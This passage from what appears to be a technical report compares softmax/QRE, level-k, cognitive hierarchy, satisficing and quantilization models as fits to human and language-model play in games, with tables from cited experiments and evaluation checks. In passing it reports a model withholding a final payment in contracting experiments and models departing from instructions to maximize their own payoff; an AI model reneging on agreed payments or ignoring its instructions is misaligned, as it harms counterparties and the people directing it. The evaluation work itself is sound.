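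If limiting an AI's output to a few bits is not enough to make it safe, quantilization should not be enough either. But the two limits match only approximately, and small differences in bits matter because 20 extra bits raise the cap by a factor of about a million. The second half of the argument also assumes a base distribution that favours short descriptions. If the base distribution imitates people, a harmful strategy could have a short description but still be extremely unlikely, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it even though the optimizer could.

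The same arithmetic means quantilization takes a lot of compute. Ten bits of selection require about 1,000 samples, and 20 bits require about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that using a larger model, or training one for longer, is probably a more competitive way to gain capability.

### Describing an existing agent

*RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) suggests modelling language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers, a rare attempt to use quantilization as a description. Conditioning on a prompt multiplies the probability of any text by at most 1/q, where q is the probability that a person would write that prompt. The post acknowledges that this cap is too high to rule out much, since any particular long prompt is very improbable.

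Saying that an agent trained to earn a high score behaves like a quantilizer is a stronger claim. It requires that training make all options above some cutoff more common by the same factor and eliminate all options below it. An evaluator with access to the model from before that training could check this by comparing how often each version picks each option. There is reason to expect a different result. Khalaf and colleagues note that the solution to the usual objective for training language models on human feedback is softmax choice weighted by the base distribution. Training that reached this solution would raise the probability of the best options by a larger factor than that of good ones.

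## How well the models fit human play

Most of the evidence on how well the four models fit human play in games concerns softmax choice, in the form of QRE. The main alternatives to QRE are models in which players reason only a few steps about one another. These often predict human play better than QRE does, so evaluators need to know them too.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In a level-k model, every player has a level. A level-0 player picks each of n actions with a probability of 1/n. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. The economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant in 2004, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own, in their true proportions. Its usual form assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution:

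share of players at level m = e^(−tau) × tau^m ÷ m!

Tau is the average number of steps. If tau is 1, 37% of players are at level 0, 37% at level 1, 18% at level 2 and 8% at higher levels.

Quantal cognitive hierarchy keeps these beliefs but replaces the best response with a softmax response to the mixture of lower levels.

The 11–20 game shows how the three models differ. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Against a level-0 player, who makes each request 10% of the time, asking for 19 brings 19 + 10% × 20 = 21 on average, and asking for 20 brings only 20. With tau at 1 and lambda at 0.5 per shekel, the models predict these requests:

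| Level | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy | Quantal cognitive hierarchy, two or three likeliest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 (32%), 18 and 20 (19% each) |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 (36%), 19 (31%) |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 18 (39%), 19 (26%) |

In the level-k model, a level 3 player expects the other player to request 18 and therefore requests 17. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level 3 player expects many opponents to be at level 1 and request 19, so 18 is still a better choice than 17.

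In all three models, players misjudge each other because everyone above level 0 believes that nobody else reasons as far as they do. QRE instead assumes that players know exactly how noisy the others' choices are.

### Ten data sets

The most thorough comparison is by Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*. They pooled ten published data sets with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, most of which gave each player three actions. They compared five models, as well as Nash equilibrium:

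- QRE.
- Level-k, with levels 0 to 2 and a fixed error rate for each level above 0.
- Cognitive hierarchy with Poisson levels.
- Noisy introspection, in which players reason about each other without a fixed limit, but each further step is noisier.
- Quantal level-k, which combines levels 0 to 2 with softmax. Level-2 players can be wrong about how precise level-1 players are.

Each model was fitted to nine-tenths of the games and scored by the probability it gave to people's choices in the remaining tenth. This was repeated until every game had been held out, and the whole procedure was run ten times with different random splits. A good fit to the training games was a poor guide to the score on the held-out games. Within a data set, the ranking of the models was the same on training and test games only 45% of the time. One variant with eight parameters ranked fifth in training and fourteenth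 in testing.

Of the five models, quantal level-k fit the pooled data best, and on most individual data sets no other model was significantly better. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy came next, nearly tied, followed by QRE and noisy introspection, and then Nash equilibrium. On individual data sets, however, QRE and noisy introspection beat level-k and cognitive hierarchy about as often as they lost to them. Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that limited reasoning and payoff-sensitive errors are separate features of human play, and that a good model needs both.

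They report how many times more likely the held-out choices are under a model than under random choice. For cognitive hierarchy, this factor is about 10^90. It is so large because it multiplies over a tenth of the data, or about 1,400 choices. Spread evenly over those choices, it is a factor of 1.16 each. In a game with three actions, that raises the typical probability of the action a person chose from 33% to about 39%:

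| Model | Parameters | Held-out score | Typical probability of the chosen action, if there are three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 10^90 | 38.7% |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 10^108.7 | 39.9% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, Poisson levels | 2 | 10^110.5 | 40.0% |
| Best variant of quantal level-k | 7 | 10^113.5 | 40.2% |

These percentages are low partly because people choose different actions in the same game. If they split 60%, 30% and 10% among three actions, even a model that predicted exactly that split would score only 41%. So the models may capture much of what is predictable, but none can reliably predict what one person will do in one game.

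Wright and Leyton-Brown could not score Nash equilibrium without modifying it. In 82% of the games, somebody chose an action that has zero probability in every equilibrium, so the data would be impossible under the theory. They therefore let players choose at random with some probability, and the best-fitting probability was well over half.

QRE may have been at a disadvantage in the 2017 comparison because all payoffs were converted to expected cents. *Beyond Equilibrium* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2010), an earlier study of six of the data sets, tried several ways of putting payoffs on a common scale. Within most individual experiments, QRE predicted best from the raw numbers that people saw, whatever a point was worth in money. On the pooled data, converting payoffs to expected cents made its predictions much worse, while rescaling every game to run from 0 to 1 worked well. Scaling cannot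 explain the whole ranking, since quantal level-k also has lambdas and still came first, but QRE's distance from the top is less certain than its rank suggests.

### What the fitted parameters mean

A model can predict play well even if its assumptions about how people reason are wrong. To check for this, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated how plausible each combination of parameter values was, given the data. In quantal level-k, level-2 players appeared to believe that level-1 players had a lambda of 0.05 for each cent of payoff, while the fitted value for level-1 players was 0.16. Level-2 players might underestimate others this much, or they might expect a mixture of level-1 and completely random players, as cognitive hierarchy assumes, which would lead them to play in nearly the same way.

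Quantal cognitive hierarchy with Poisson levels predicted play slightly better than quantal level-k, and it has two parameters instead of five. The researchers who tested it recommend it for predicting one-shot play, with starting values of 0.20 for lambda (for payoffs in cents) and 1.12 for tau. At this lambda, a player above level 0 picks the better of two actions 55% of the time if it pays one cent more and 88% of the time if it pays ten cents more.

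On the pooled data, tau for ordinary cognitive hierarchy was almost certainly between 0.70 and 0.76. Camerer, Ho and Chong had suggested 1.5, which later researchers often cited as an established finding, but only the smallest of the ten data sets supported a value near 1.5.

Most surprising was the number of people who seemed not to reason about the other player at all. Quantal level-k put 32% of people at level 0, although many studies assume that there are almost none. It is hard to imagine a third of paid volunteers choosing completely at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, therefore looked for simple rules that a person could follow without thinking about the other player's incentives. The best short list had four. Such a player leans towards an action if it:

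- offers the highest possible payoff,
- has the best worst case,
- can lead to the most equal outcome, or
- would pay the most if both players chose the same action.

Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal cognitive hierarchy fit human play much better when a weighted mix of these rules replaced random level-0 play. The two weaker models improved the most, so the three ended up much closer in fit. Equality had the largest weight of the four rules, followed by the highest possible payoff.

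The better description of level 0 also changed how much reasoning people seemed to do. Adding graded versions of the same rules, so that a slightly lower payoff was only slightly less attractive, raised the estimated share of level-0 players to 65%. The 2010 study, which used quantal level-k on six data sets, had estimated 54%. The estimate depends so heavily on the rest of the model that it cannot be read as a measurement of how many people think strategically. The same problem affects a report that an AI agent "reasons at level 2", because a different level-0 rule could assign the agent a different level based on the same choices.

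### Guards and attackers

Security games offer a more direct comparison between epsilon-optimality and softmax. A defender has too few guards for all the targets and chooses the probability of protecting each one. The attacker sees these probabilities and picks a target. Researchers built models of these games to schedule patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, at first assuming that attackers always choose the best target.

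Two algorithms relax this assumption. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) introduced COBRA, which assumes that the attacker may choose any target within epsilon of the best, and optimizes the defender's strategy against whichever of these is worst for the defender. BRQR ("best response to quantal response") maximizes the defender's average payoff on the assumption that the attacker chooses by softmax.

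*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested both on people recruited online. Three guards protected eight gates. Each player saw every gate's probability of being guarded, the reward for opening it if it was unguarded and the penalty if it was guarded, and then chose one to open. Each point was worth one cent. Seven sets of payoffs, with ten defence strategies for each, made 70 combinations, and each player faced 40 of them. The researchers had estimated lambda from other people's choices, at 0.76 from an older experiment and 0.55 from a new one.

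They published how often people attacked each gate. Multiplying these frequencies by the defender's expected payoff at each gate gives the defender's average, in points per game:

| Payoff set | Defence against a perfect attacker | COBRA | BRQR, lambda = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.59 | −0.38 | 0.21 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
| 3 | −0.67 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2.06 | −1.13 | −0.13 |
| 5 | −1.32 | −0.79 | −0.62 |
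| 6 | −0.97 | −1.11 | −0.68 |
| 7 | −1.85 | −1.25 | −1.04 |
| Average | −1.23 | −0.64 | −0.14 |

BRQR's lead over COBRA was statistically significant in five of the seven sets, though only at the 10% level in set 4. Preparing for a perfect attacker was usually the worst of the three approaches, which is unsurprising because 67% of attacks were not on the attacker's best gate. COBRA allowed for many of these mistakes. Its margin for error, epsilon, was 2 to 2.9 points when the largest possible reward was 10, but 35% of attacks were still on gates outside that margin.

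Gate 6 in set 2 shows how this hurt the defender. Attackers gained 1 point there if the gate was unguarded and lost 10 if it was guarded, so COBRA treated it as too unattractive to attack and never guarded it. But 14% of people attacked it, and the defender lost 6 points each time. BRQR gave every gate at least a small probability of attack and guarded this one 16% of the time. Only 2% of people then attacked it. The defender lost an average of 0.87 points per game to attacks on gate 6 under COBRA and 0.09 under BRQR.

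However, COBRA combines epsilon-optimality with the assumption that people misjudge the probabilities they are shown. With the probabilities as stated, gate 6 was only 2.2 points worse for the attacker than the best gate, which is within the margin of 2.9, but the adjustment for misjudgement moved it outside that margin. Some of COBRA's losses may therefore come from the adjustment rather than the epsilon model.

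A much larger epsilon would not have solved the problem. Once the margin includes every gate, the defender is preparing for the worst possible attack, but with only three guards, the defender needs to know which attacks are likely. Yang and colleagues also tested this worst-case strategy, and it did significantly worse than BRQR in all seven sets.

Softmax also fit human play imperfectly. Yang and colleagues found that people were drawn to the least-guarded gate more than its expected payoff would justify, so they added a bonus for that gate to the softmax formula. They tested the resulting defence on four more sets of payoffs. It did significantly better than BRQR in the two sets where BRQR had left a high-value gate poorly guarded, and about equally well in the other two.

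The next algorithm, MATCH, from Pita, John and colleagues in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, limits how much an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender, instead of predicting what the attacker will do. In the version they tested, if the attacker chooses a gate worth 2 points less to the attacker than the best one, the defender can lose at most 2 points more than from an attack on the best gate. MATCH has no sharp cutoff like COBRA's, and the defender does not have to estimate lambda. In 8,823 games with 363 people and 104 sets of payoffs, MATCH did at least as well as BRQR in over 90% of the sets.

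A later softmax model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), replaces the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum:

subjective utility = w1 × probability of a guard + w2 × reward + w3 × penalty

SUQR's weights are estimated from people's past choices, so the model can describe an attacker who worries more about guards than the payoffs justify. In further experiments, defences based on SUQR outperformed MATCH. The best model therefore depended on whether attackers were trying to maximize expected payoff, as well as on the shape of the noise in their choices.

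All these experiments treat each attack as a separate decision. Kar, Fang and colleagues argue in *A Game of Thrones* that existing models work badly for the defender in repeated games. One reason is that the models learn from past attacks but don't account for how attackers will adapt to their own successes and failures.

### Noise that depends on the game

Researchers designed most of the 142 games in the pooled data to vary particular features, such as the number of equilibria, so the games are not a random sample and a model's ranking could depend on which features the researchers chose. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected over 90,000 human choices in more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted people's play better than the leading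 theories did, including models built on quantal response and level-k reasoning.

The network's advantage means that some of what these theories treat as random noise is predictable from the game. Zhu and colleagues then constrained the network to make its predictions easier to interpret. They found that the complexity of the game affects both how precisely people respond to payoffs and how well they reason about the other player.

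A single lambda cannot capture how players' accuracy varies with a game's complexity. Suppose the better of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other in every game. Players have a lambda of 3 in simple games, where they choose the better action 95% of the time, and 0.5 in complicated ones, where they choose it 62% of the time. An analyst who fits one lambda to an equal number of both gets 1.3, which predicts 79% everywhere. That is too low for the simple games and too high for the complicated ones. The prediction for complicated games is even worse if all the data come from simple games, because the analyst would expect 95% there as well.

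In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) also used machine learning to improve existing theories. They trained an algorithm on past experiments and examined the games where it was right and the economic models were wrong. These games led them to add risk aversion to the level-1 model, which improved its predictions. They then had people play new, algorithmically generated games. The best predictions came from a hybrid that used a short series of questions about each game to choose between two economic models. An evaluator might similarly need different error models for different kinds of task.

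### From people to AI agents

Of the four original models in this comparison, only softmax has been fitted to large sets of human choices in games. Wright and Leyton-Brown considered epsilon-equilibrium but did not test it, because it can still assign zero probability to actions that people take. They also knew of no algorithm for describing all of a game's epsilon-equilibria, of which there are infinitely many for any epsilon above zero. COBRA could be compared with softmax only after adding the assumption that the attacker does whatever is worst for the defender.

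Experiments in which one person searches through a list support satisficing well, but there is still no suitable data from games for testing satisficing equilibrium. There also seems to be no comparable attempt to fit quantilization to human play. This lack of tests is not evidence against these models, but it means that softmax has mostly been compared in games with Nash equilibrium, which fits human play less well, and with level-k and related models.

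Even the best-supported model needs its parameters re-estimated for each new population of players, as Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend. In their data, Nash equilibrium did unusually well on one experiment, perhaps because the players were advanced finance and accounting students. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that real attackers may differ from people recruited online. Language models differ from human players much more than these groups of people differ from one another.

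Some parts of the fitted models also reflect specifically human tendencies. The level-0 rules give a large weight to equality, which an agent trained to win may ignore. SUQR's weights reflect how people feel about risk and punishment. An AI agent might have learned these tendencies from human text, or its developer might have removed them through training, so an evaluator has to measure them in the agent.

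In human data, a mixture of levels usually represents different people, each of whom plays a game once. In an agent evaluation, the mixture may instead come from a thousand runs of one agent. If 30% of those runs look like level 0, the agent might be choosing between strategies at random, or it might reason well with one wording of the rules and fail completely with another. The pooled choices could be identical either way, but in the second case the evaluator could predict most of the failures from the prompt.

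## How well the models fit language models

Researchers have fitted several of the models from human experiments to the choices of language models. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 language models on 13 one-shot games, with 30 runs of each game at a temperature of 1. They used truncated QRE, which combines a cognitive hierarchy with softmax choice and has two parameters:

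- Tau is the average number of reasoning steps, as in the cognitive hierarchy model.
- Gamma, the contextual scaling, sets how strongly payoffs affect choices in a particular game. A player at level k has a lambda of gamma × k.

Level-0 players therefore choose at random, and level-3 players have three times the lambda of level-1 players. Jia and colleagues estimated both parameters separately for each game. Gamma was meant to absorb the difficulty of the game, so that tau would measure only the depth of reasoning. These are some of their estimates of tau:

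| Model | Competitive game | Competitive game, higher stakes | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.741 | 4.311 | 2.800 | 0.143 |
| o3-mini | 1.309 | 2.087 | 3.550 | 3.352 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.075 | 1.198 | 3.550 | 2.718 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.599 | 1.435 | 2.398 | 2.564 |
| GPT-4o | 1.543 | 1.936 | 0.602 | 1.665 |

Tau does not measure a stable ability, because the same model can have very different values in different games. o1 has the highest tau of all 22 models in the basic competitive game and the lowest in the basic prisoner's dilemma. The higher-stakes version of the competitive game roughly doubles every payoff, which should change gamma rather than tau, but QwQ-32B's tau fell from 3.6 to 1.4.

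### Two parameters and one frequency

Part of this instability comes from the fitting. The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions and is the same for both players, so 30 runs yield a single number, the share of cooperative choices, and many combinations of tau and gamma can produce the same share.

Suppose a language model cooperates in 6 of 30 runs, or 20%. If gamma is very large, everyone above level 0 always defects, so all the cooperation comes from level-0 players, who cooperate half the time. Level-0 players must then be 40% of the population, which gives a tau of 0.92. If gamma is 0.5, higher-level players also cooperate by mistake, and a tau of about 2.5 gives the same 20%. Both pairs of values fit the data, so we can't tell from it which is right. Games with more actions, or with different payoffs for the two players, provide more frequencies to fit.

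Thirty runs are also too few to measure a high tau. With a very large gamma, two cooperative choices in 30 give a tau of 2.0, one gives 2.7, and zero gives no finite estimate. The value 4.225 appears 12 times in the results for two games in which players are unsure which payoffs apply. It is probably a ceiling reached by models that made no mistakes.

These problems make comparisons between prompts hard to interpret. When Jia and colleagues asked models to reason step by step in the basic competitive game, Claude 3 Opus's tau rose from 1.1 to 4.3, while GPT-4o's fell from 1.5 to 0.5.

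### Shallow reasoning or a preference for cooperating

According to the fitted model, o1 chose almost at random in the prisoner's dilemma. With o1's tau of 0.143, 87% of players are at level 0, and the predicted cooperation rate is between 43% and 50% whatever gamma is. If gamma is very large, 13 cooperative choices in 30 would produce a tau estimate of exactly 0.143.

Shallow reasoning is an odd explanation for this, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so o1 did not have to predict anyone's behaviour. The same model scored 4.741 in a game where the best action depends on the opponent. It seems more likely that o1 sometimes favoured the cooperative outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that language models are "surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest". However, the models were instructed to maximize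 their own number, so cooperating could also be a failure to follow instructions.

An evaluator could test this by removing the other player's payoffs from the prompt and rerunning the game. If the model still picked the lower-paying action almost half the time, it would probably be making a mistake. If it switched to defection, then the other player's payoffs, or at least the game's resemblance to a famous dilemma, must have influenced its earlier choices.

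In games where the best action does depend on the opponent, a low tau is ambiguous in another way. The language model may predict the opponent badly, or predict well and then fail to act on the prediction, and a tau fitted to choices alone combines both faults in one number. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looked for the two faults by reading information from language models' internal states. The models often held useful information about the game but did not maintain it stably or use it reliably.

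### A bluffing study and its correction

Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted lambda to seven models, but in the second version of their paper they withdraw much of the first. Of their 1,855 games, those of Strategic Claim matter most for lambda. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold above which to challenge the opponent's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who challenges a truthful claim loses 2 points and the opponent gains 2.

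The token limit that had led to empty answers being recorded as defections in the prisoner's dilemma also distorted this game. The software replaced each empty answer with a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5. These replacements made up 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves, 86% of GPT-5-mini's and 30% of all moves. Because a claim of 1 can never be a bluff, they lowered the recorded bluffing rate. Among players with a number from 1 to 3, the recorded rate fell to 0.344 by the last two rounds, but the rate among real answers was 0.515.

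The first version calculated an equilibrium rate of 0.340 and reported that the models converged on it. That rate was also wrong because it came from payoffs that the game did not use. With the real payoffs, a challenger breaks even when the probability p of a bluff satisfies 4p = 2(1 − p), so p is 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun found, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and the others never do. For example, everyone with a 6 and half of those with a 1 claim 6, so a third of those claims are bluffs. Because players with a 3 never bluff, the bluffing rate among players with a 1, 2 or 3 is 2/3.

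Lambda could be refitted for only five models, and ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. These estimates still use a utility formula based on the first version's payoffs and fixed assumptions about how players update their beliefs. They measure how closely choices follow that formula, not how well the models played the game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the fitted lambda was zero for all six models with enough real answers. A lambda of zero normally means random choice, but GPT-4o-mini cooperated 99.5% of the time. The fit returned zero because the utility formula gave cooperation a lower value than defection on average, and no positive lambda can make the lower-valued action the more likely one.

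Pechon-Elkins and Chun then compared QRE with a much simpler rival, a fixed bluffing rate for each model. They fitted both to 70% of the games and scored them on the other 30%, using five different splits. The last three columns show the typical probability that each method gave to the model's actual choice between bluffing and honesty, so 50% is no better than a coin toss:

| Model | Lambda, all claims | Bluffing rate | Fixed rate for each model | Equilibrium rate of 2/3 | QRE |
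|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 73% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 63% | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 29% | 55% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 11% | 70% | 36% | 50% |

The fixed rate beat QRE for every model. The equilibrium rate did about as well for the three models that happened to bluff about two-thirds of the time, but the detailed equilibrium strategy failed for all five. Claude Haiku, for instance, bluffed with 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s, but players in equilibrium never bluff with a 3. The results for Gemini 2.5 are less certain because its answers were cut short and the software recovered its moves from the text.

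Pechon-Elkins and Chun now treat lambda as a summary of the data that depends on the payoffs and the model. They no longer interpret it as a measure of rationality or compare it with values estimated for humans.

### Fixed levels of reasoning

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy fits have similar weaknesses. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, fitted both to six models that played 15 games for 30 rounds each. In some conditions, a model could first discuss the game with an adviser, which was another copy of itself, or see the results of all earlier rounds. The average levels were:

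| Model | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k | Level-k, with adviser | Level-k, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Qwen-max | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 |

Llama ranks first under level-k and third under cognitive hierarchy, although both are fitted to the same choices. Talking to an adviser lowered the level-k estimate for every model except DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues suggest that the advice may make models more cooperative, in which case the lower level could again reflect a preference. Seeing the history raised every estimate, but a model can learn from past rounds which action gives a higher payoff without reasoning more deeply about its opponent.

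Liu and colleagues also found that each model's level varied little between opponents, and concluded that the benchmark is robust. The small variation is weak evidence of robustness in the basic condition, because the prompt contained the rules and the round number but nothing about the opponent or its earlier moves. The model therefore had no information it could use to adapt to its opponent.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) examined how a model's settings affect its apparent level. The study used six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and varied the temperature, numerical precision, training and wording, for 360 combinations in total. In one game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level 1 guesses 33, level 2 guesses 22, and the equilibrium guess is 0. People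 in the original experiment averaged about 37.

Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.4 at every temperature. The number of reasoning steps this implies depends on the assumed starting point. It is less than one step from 50 but exactly two from 100, since 100 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44.4. Numerical precision mattered even more for the 3-billion-parameter model, which guessed about 0.9 with 4-bit weights, 44.5 with 8-bit weights and 39.2 with 16-bit weights. An evaluator who tested only the 4-bit version might have concluded that the model reasoned almost all the way to equilibrium.

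In the other game, groups of four chose how much to contribute to a shared pot in each of ten rounds. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when told that others had contributed more on average, and this effect was about as strong as it is in people. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But it almost never cut its contribution in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that models recall a level of reasoning associated with a type of game and keep to it, instead of working out what to do during play.

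This may be true of Qwen 2.5, but it does not generalize to current agents. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, usually withheld its final payment in the contracting experiments. The contribution results are also weak evidence for level-k. Contributing nothing is always the best response in that game, so any player above level 0 should contribute nothing. Steady contributions could equally reflect a preference for cooperation.

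*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes a general theory of how language models differ from people. It divides a person's choice into a strategic baseline, such as an equilibrium, and a deviation caused by limited computation. Under this theory, language models should produce only the baseline in familiar games, because their training text contains the worked solutions. The paper proposes four tests of whether a model's deviations resemble human ones: whether they depend on other players, whether they are asymmetric, whether earlier rounds affect them, and whether they persist after a paraphrase.

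The paper's review of earlier studies includes a result that poses a problem for this theory. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The game and its solution appear in many textbooks, so under this theory the model should have defected. Teo allows QRE or level-k as the baseline where Nash equilibrium is implausible, but neither softmax QRE nor level-k with random level-0 play can produce a cooperation rate above 50%. The theory may describe newer models better than GPT-3.5.

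### Late-2026 models and untested theories

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six newer models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, on lopsided matching pennies. With reasoning turned on, all six responded to their own payoffs as row players, with slopes between 0.33 and 0.36. In equilibrium the slope would be zero. The models therefore erred in the direction that QRE predicts, as did the students in Goeree and Holt's experiment. But the slope alone does not establish QRE, because a model that just favored the largest prize would show a similar pattern.

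*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by fitting three models to language models' choices: QRE, quantal level-k, and a softmax response to fixed beliefs about the opponent. The third is useful to include because a language model may respond sensibly to payoffs without working out how the opponent will respond in turn.

None of these studies fits a satisficing or quantilization model. Small games that display every payoff at once are a poor test of satisficing because the language model does not have to search for its options. A test of quantilization would need choice frequencies from before and after training. Teo's Qwen experiments included both base models and versions trained to follow instructions, so such data are easy to collect.

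### Checks before interpreting a fit

The first check is whether the language model actually chose the recorded moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun count a move as valid only if they can recover the same action from the model's raw answer. Dropping models that failed to answer is not enough, because games against them also distort their opponents' results. In Strategic Claim, wins against such models had raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. A larger token budget or a newer model may prevent empty answers. Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, returned none in a later run.

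An evaluator should also repeat the fit with several wordings of the same rules. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried three on two models, with ten games for each:

| Wording | GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate | Claude Haiku 4.5's bluffing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a story about claims and bluffs | 8% | 59% |
| Formal description | 67% | 59% |
| Payoffs only | 65% | 58% |

GPT-4o-mini went from rarely bluffing to bluffing about as often as the equilibrium predicts when given two new wordings of the prompt, while Claude Haiku hardly changed. The cause is uncertain because only the original prompt used the word "bluff" and only the new ones showed the range of permitted claims in each round. The first version of the study reported no bluffing under the new wordings because its software treated missing data as zeros. An evaluator who used only one wording could have described GPT-4o-mini as honest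 or as a frequent bluffer, depending on the wording. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* used one wording for each cue, so it limits its conclusions to those wordings.

Evaluators need to know the temperature because it directly changes lambda. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a language model guessed which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from. Its fitted lambda was 8.93 at a temperature of 1, 13.25 at 0.5 and infinite at 0. If temperature only rescaled lambda, halving the temperature from 1 would have doubled lambda to 17.9. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a formula to convert lambda between temperatures, and measuring it at the temperature the agent will use is safer. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also varied the temperature for Claude Haiku, but 40 games were too few to show a clear effect on bluffing.

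Lambdas from different games are comparable only when the payoffs are on the same scale. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites human estimates of 4 to 16 for payoffs between 0 and 1. In its own setting, where a typical payoff is half a cent, the same range becomes 800 to 3,200 per dollar. Pechon-Elkins and Chun multiply each lambda by the average gap between the best and worst available utilities, which gives values from 1.8 to 3.8. This removes the units but cannot correct a wrong utility formula.

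Finally, a fitted model should predict better than a simple alternative on data not used to fit either. Holding out some rounds of the same game may be too easy a test. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a language model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. Its offers might match how people share $20, including people whose data were not used for fitting, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. The paper recommends testing on games that differ from those used for fitting.

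A fixed bluffing rate has the same weakness. Suppose the reward for catching a bluff in Strategic Claim rose from 4 points to 8. A challenger would then break even when one claim in five was a bluff, instead of one in three. An agent that anticipated more challenges should therefore bluff less, but the fixed rate predicts no change. If QRE fitted to the original game correctly predicted the drop, that would be better evidence that the agent responds to payoffs than any fit to the original game.

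## What each model implies about an agent's capability

A model fitted to one task is more useful if it also predicts how the agent will do when the task changes. On the ten-option menu, the softmax agent, the satisficer and the quantilizer all average about 7.75, so an evaluator using only that test would rate them equally capable. Their scores differ once the evaluator changes the menu and keeps each model's parameter fixed.

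### Higher stakes and more options

Suppose every payoff becomes ten times as large, so that the best option is worth 100 and the next best 90:

- Softmax with a lambda of 0.36 picks the second-best option exp(−0.36 × 10) = 2.7% as often as the best one, and almost never picks anything else. It takes the best option 97.3% of the time and averages 99.7.
- The satisficer still accepts anything worth at least 6, which now includes every option except the worthless one. Its average is 500 ÷ 9 = 55.6.
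- The quantilizer with q at 0.4 samples from the same four options as before, for an average of 310 ÷ 4 = 77.5.
- Epsilon-optimality with epsilon at 2.25 requires an average of at least 100 − 2.25 = 97.75.

Now restore the original payoffs and add ten worthless options:

- Each new option adds a softmax weight of 1, so the weights total 111.8 instead of 101.8, and the average falls to 790.2 ÷ 111.8 = 7.07.
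- The satisficer rejects the new options and still averages 7.75, but it inspects 4.2 options on average instead of 2.2.
- With a uniform base distribution over twenty options, the quantilizer's best 40% consists of eight options instead of four. Its average is (10 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3) ÷ 8 = 6.
- The best option is still worth 10, so epsilon-optimality still requires at least 7.75.

| Model | Original menu | Payoffs multiplied by ten | Ten worthless options added |
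|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, lambda = 0.36 | 7.76 | 99.7 | 7.07 |
| Satisficer, aspiration level 6 | 7.75 | 55.6 | 7.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 7.75 | 77.5 | 6.0 |
| Epsilon-optimality, epsilon = 2.25 | at least 7.75 | at least 97.75 | at least 7.75 |

An evaluator who knew only the original average could expect a score anywhere from 55.6 to 99.7 when the stakes rise. The softmax agent scores highest at high stakes, but adding bad options lowers its score and doesn't change the satisficer's.

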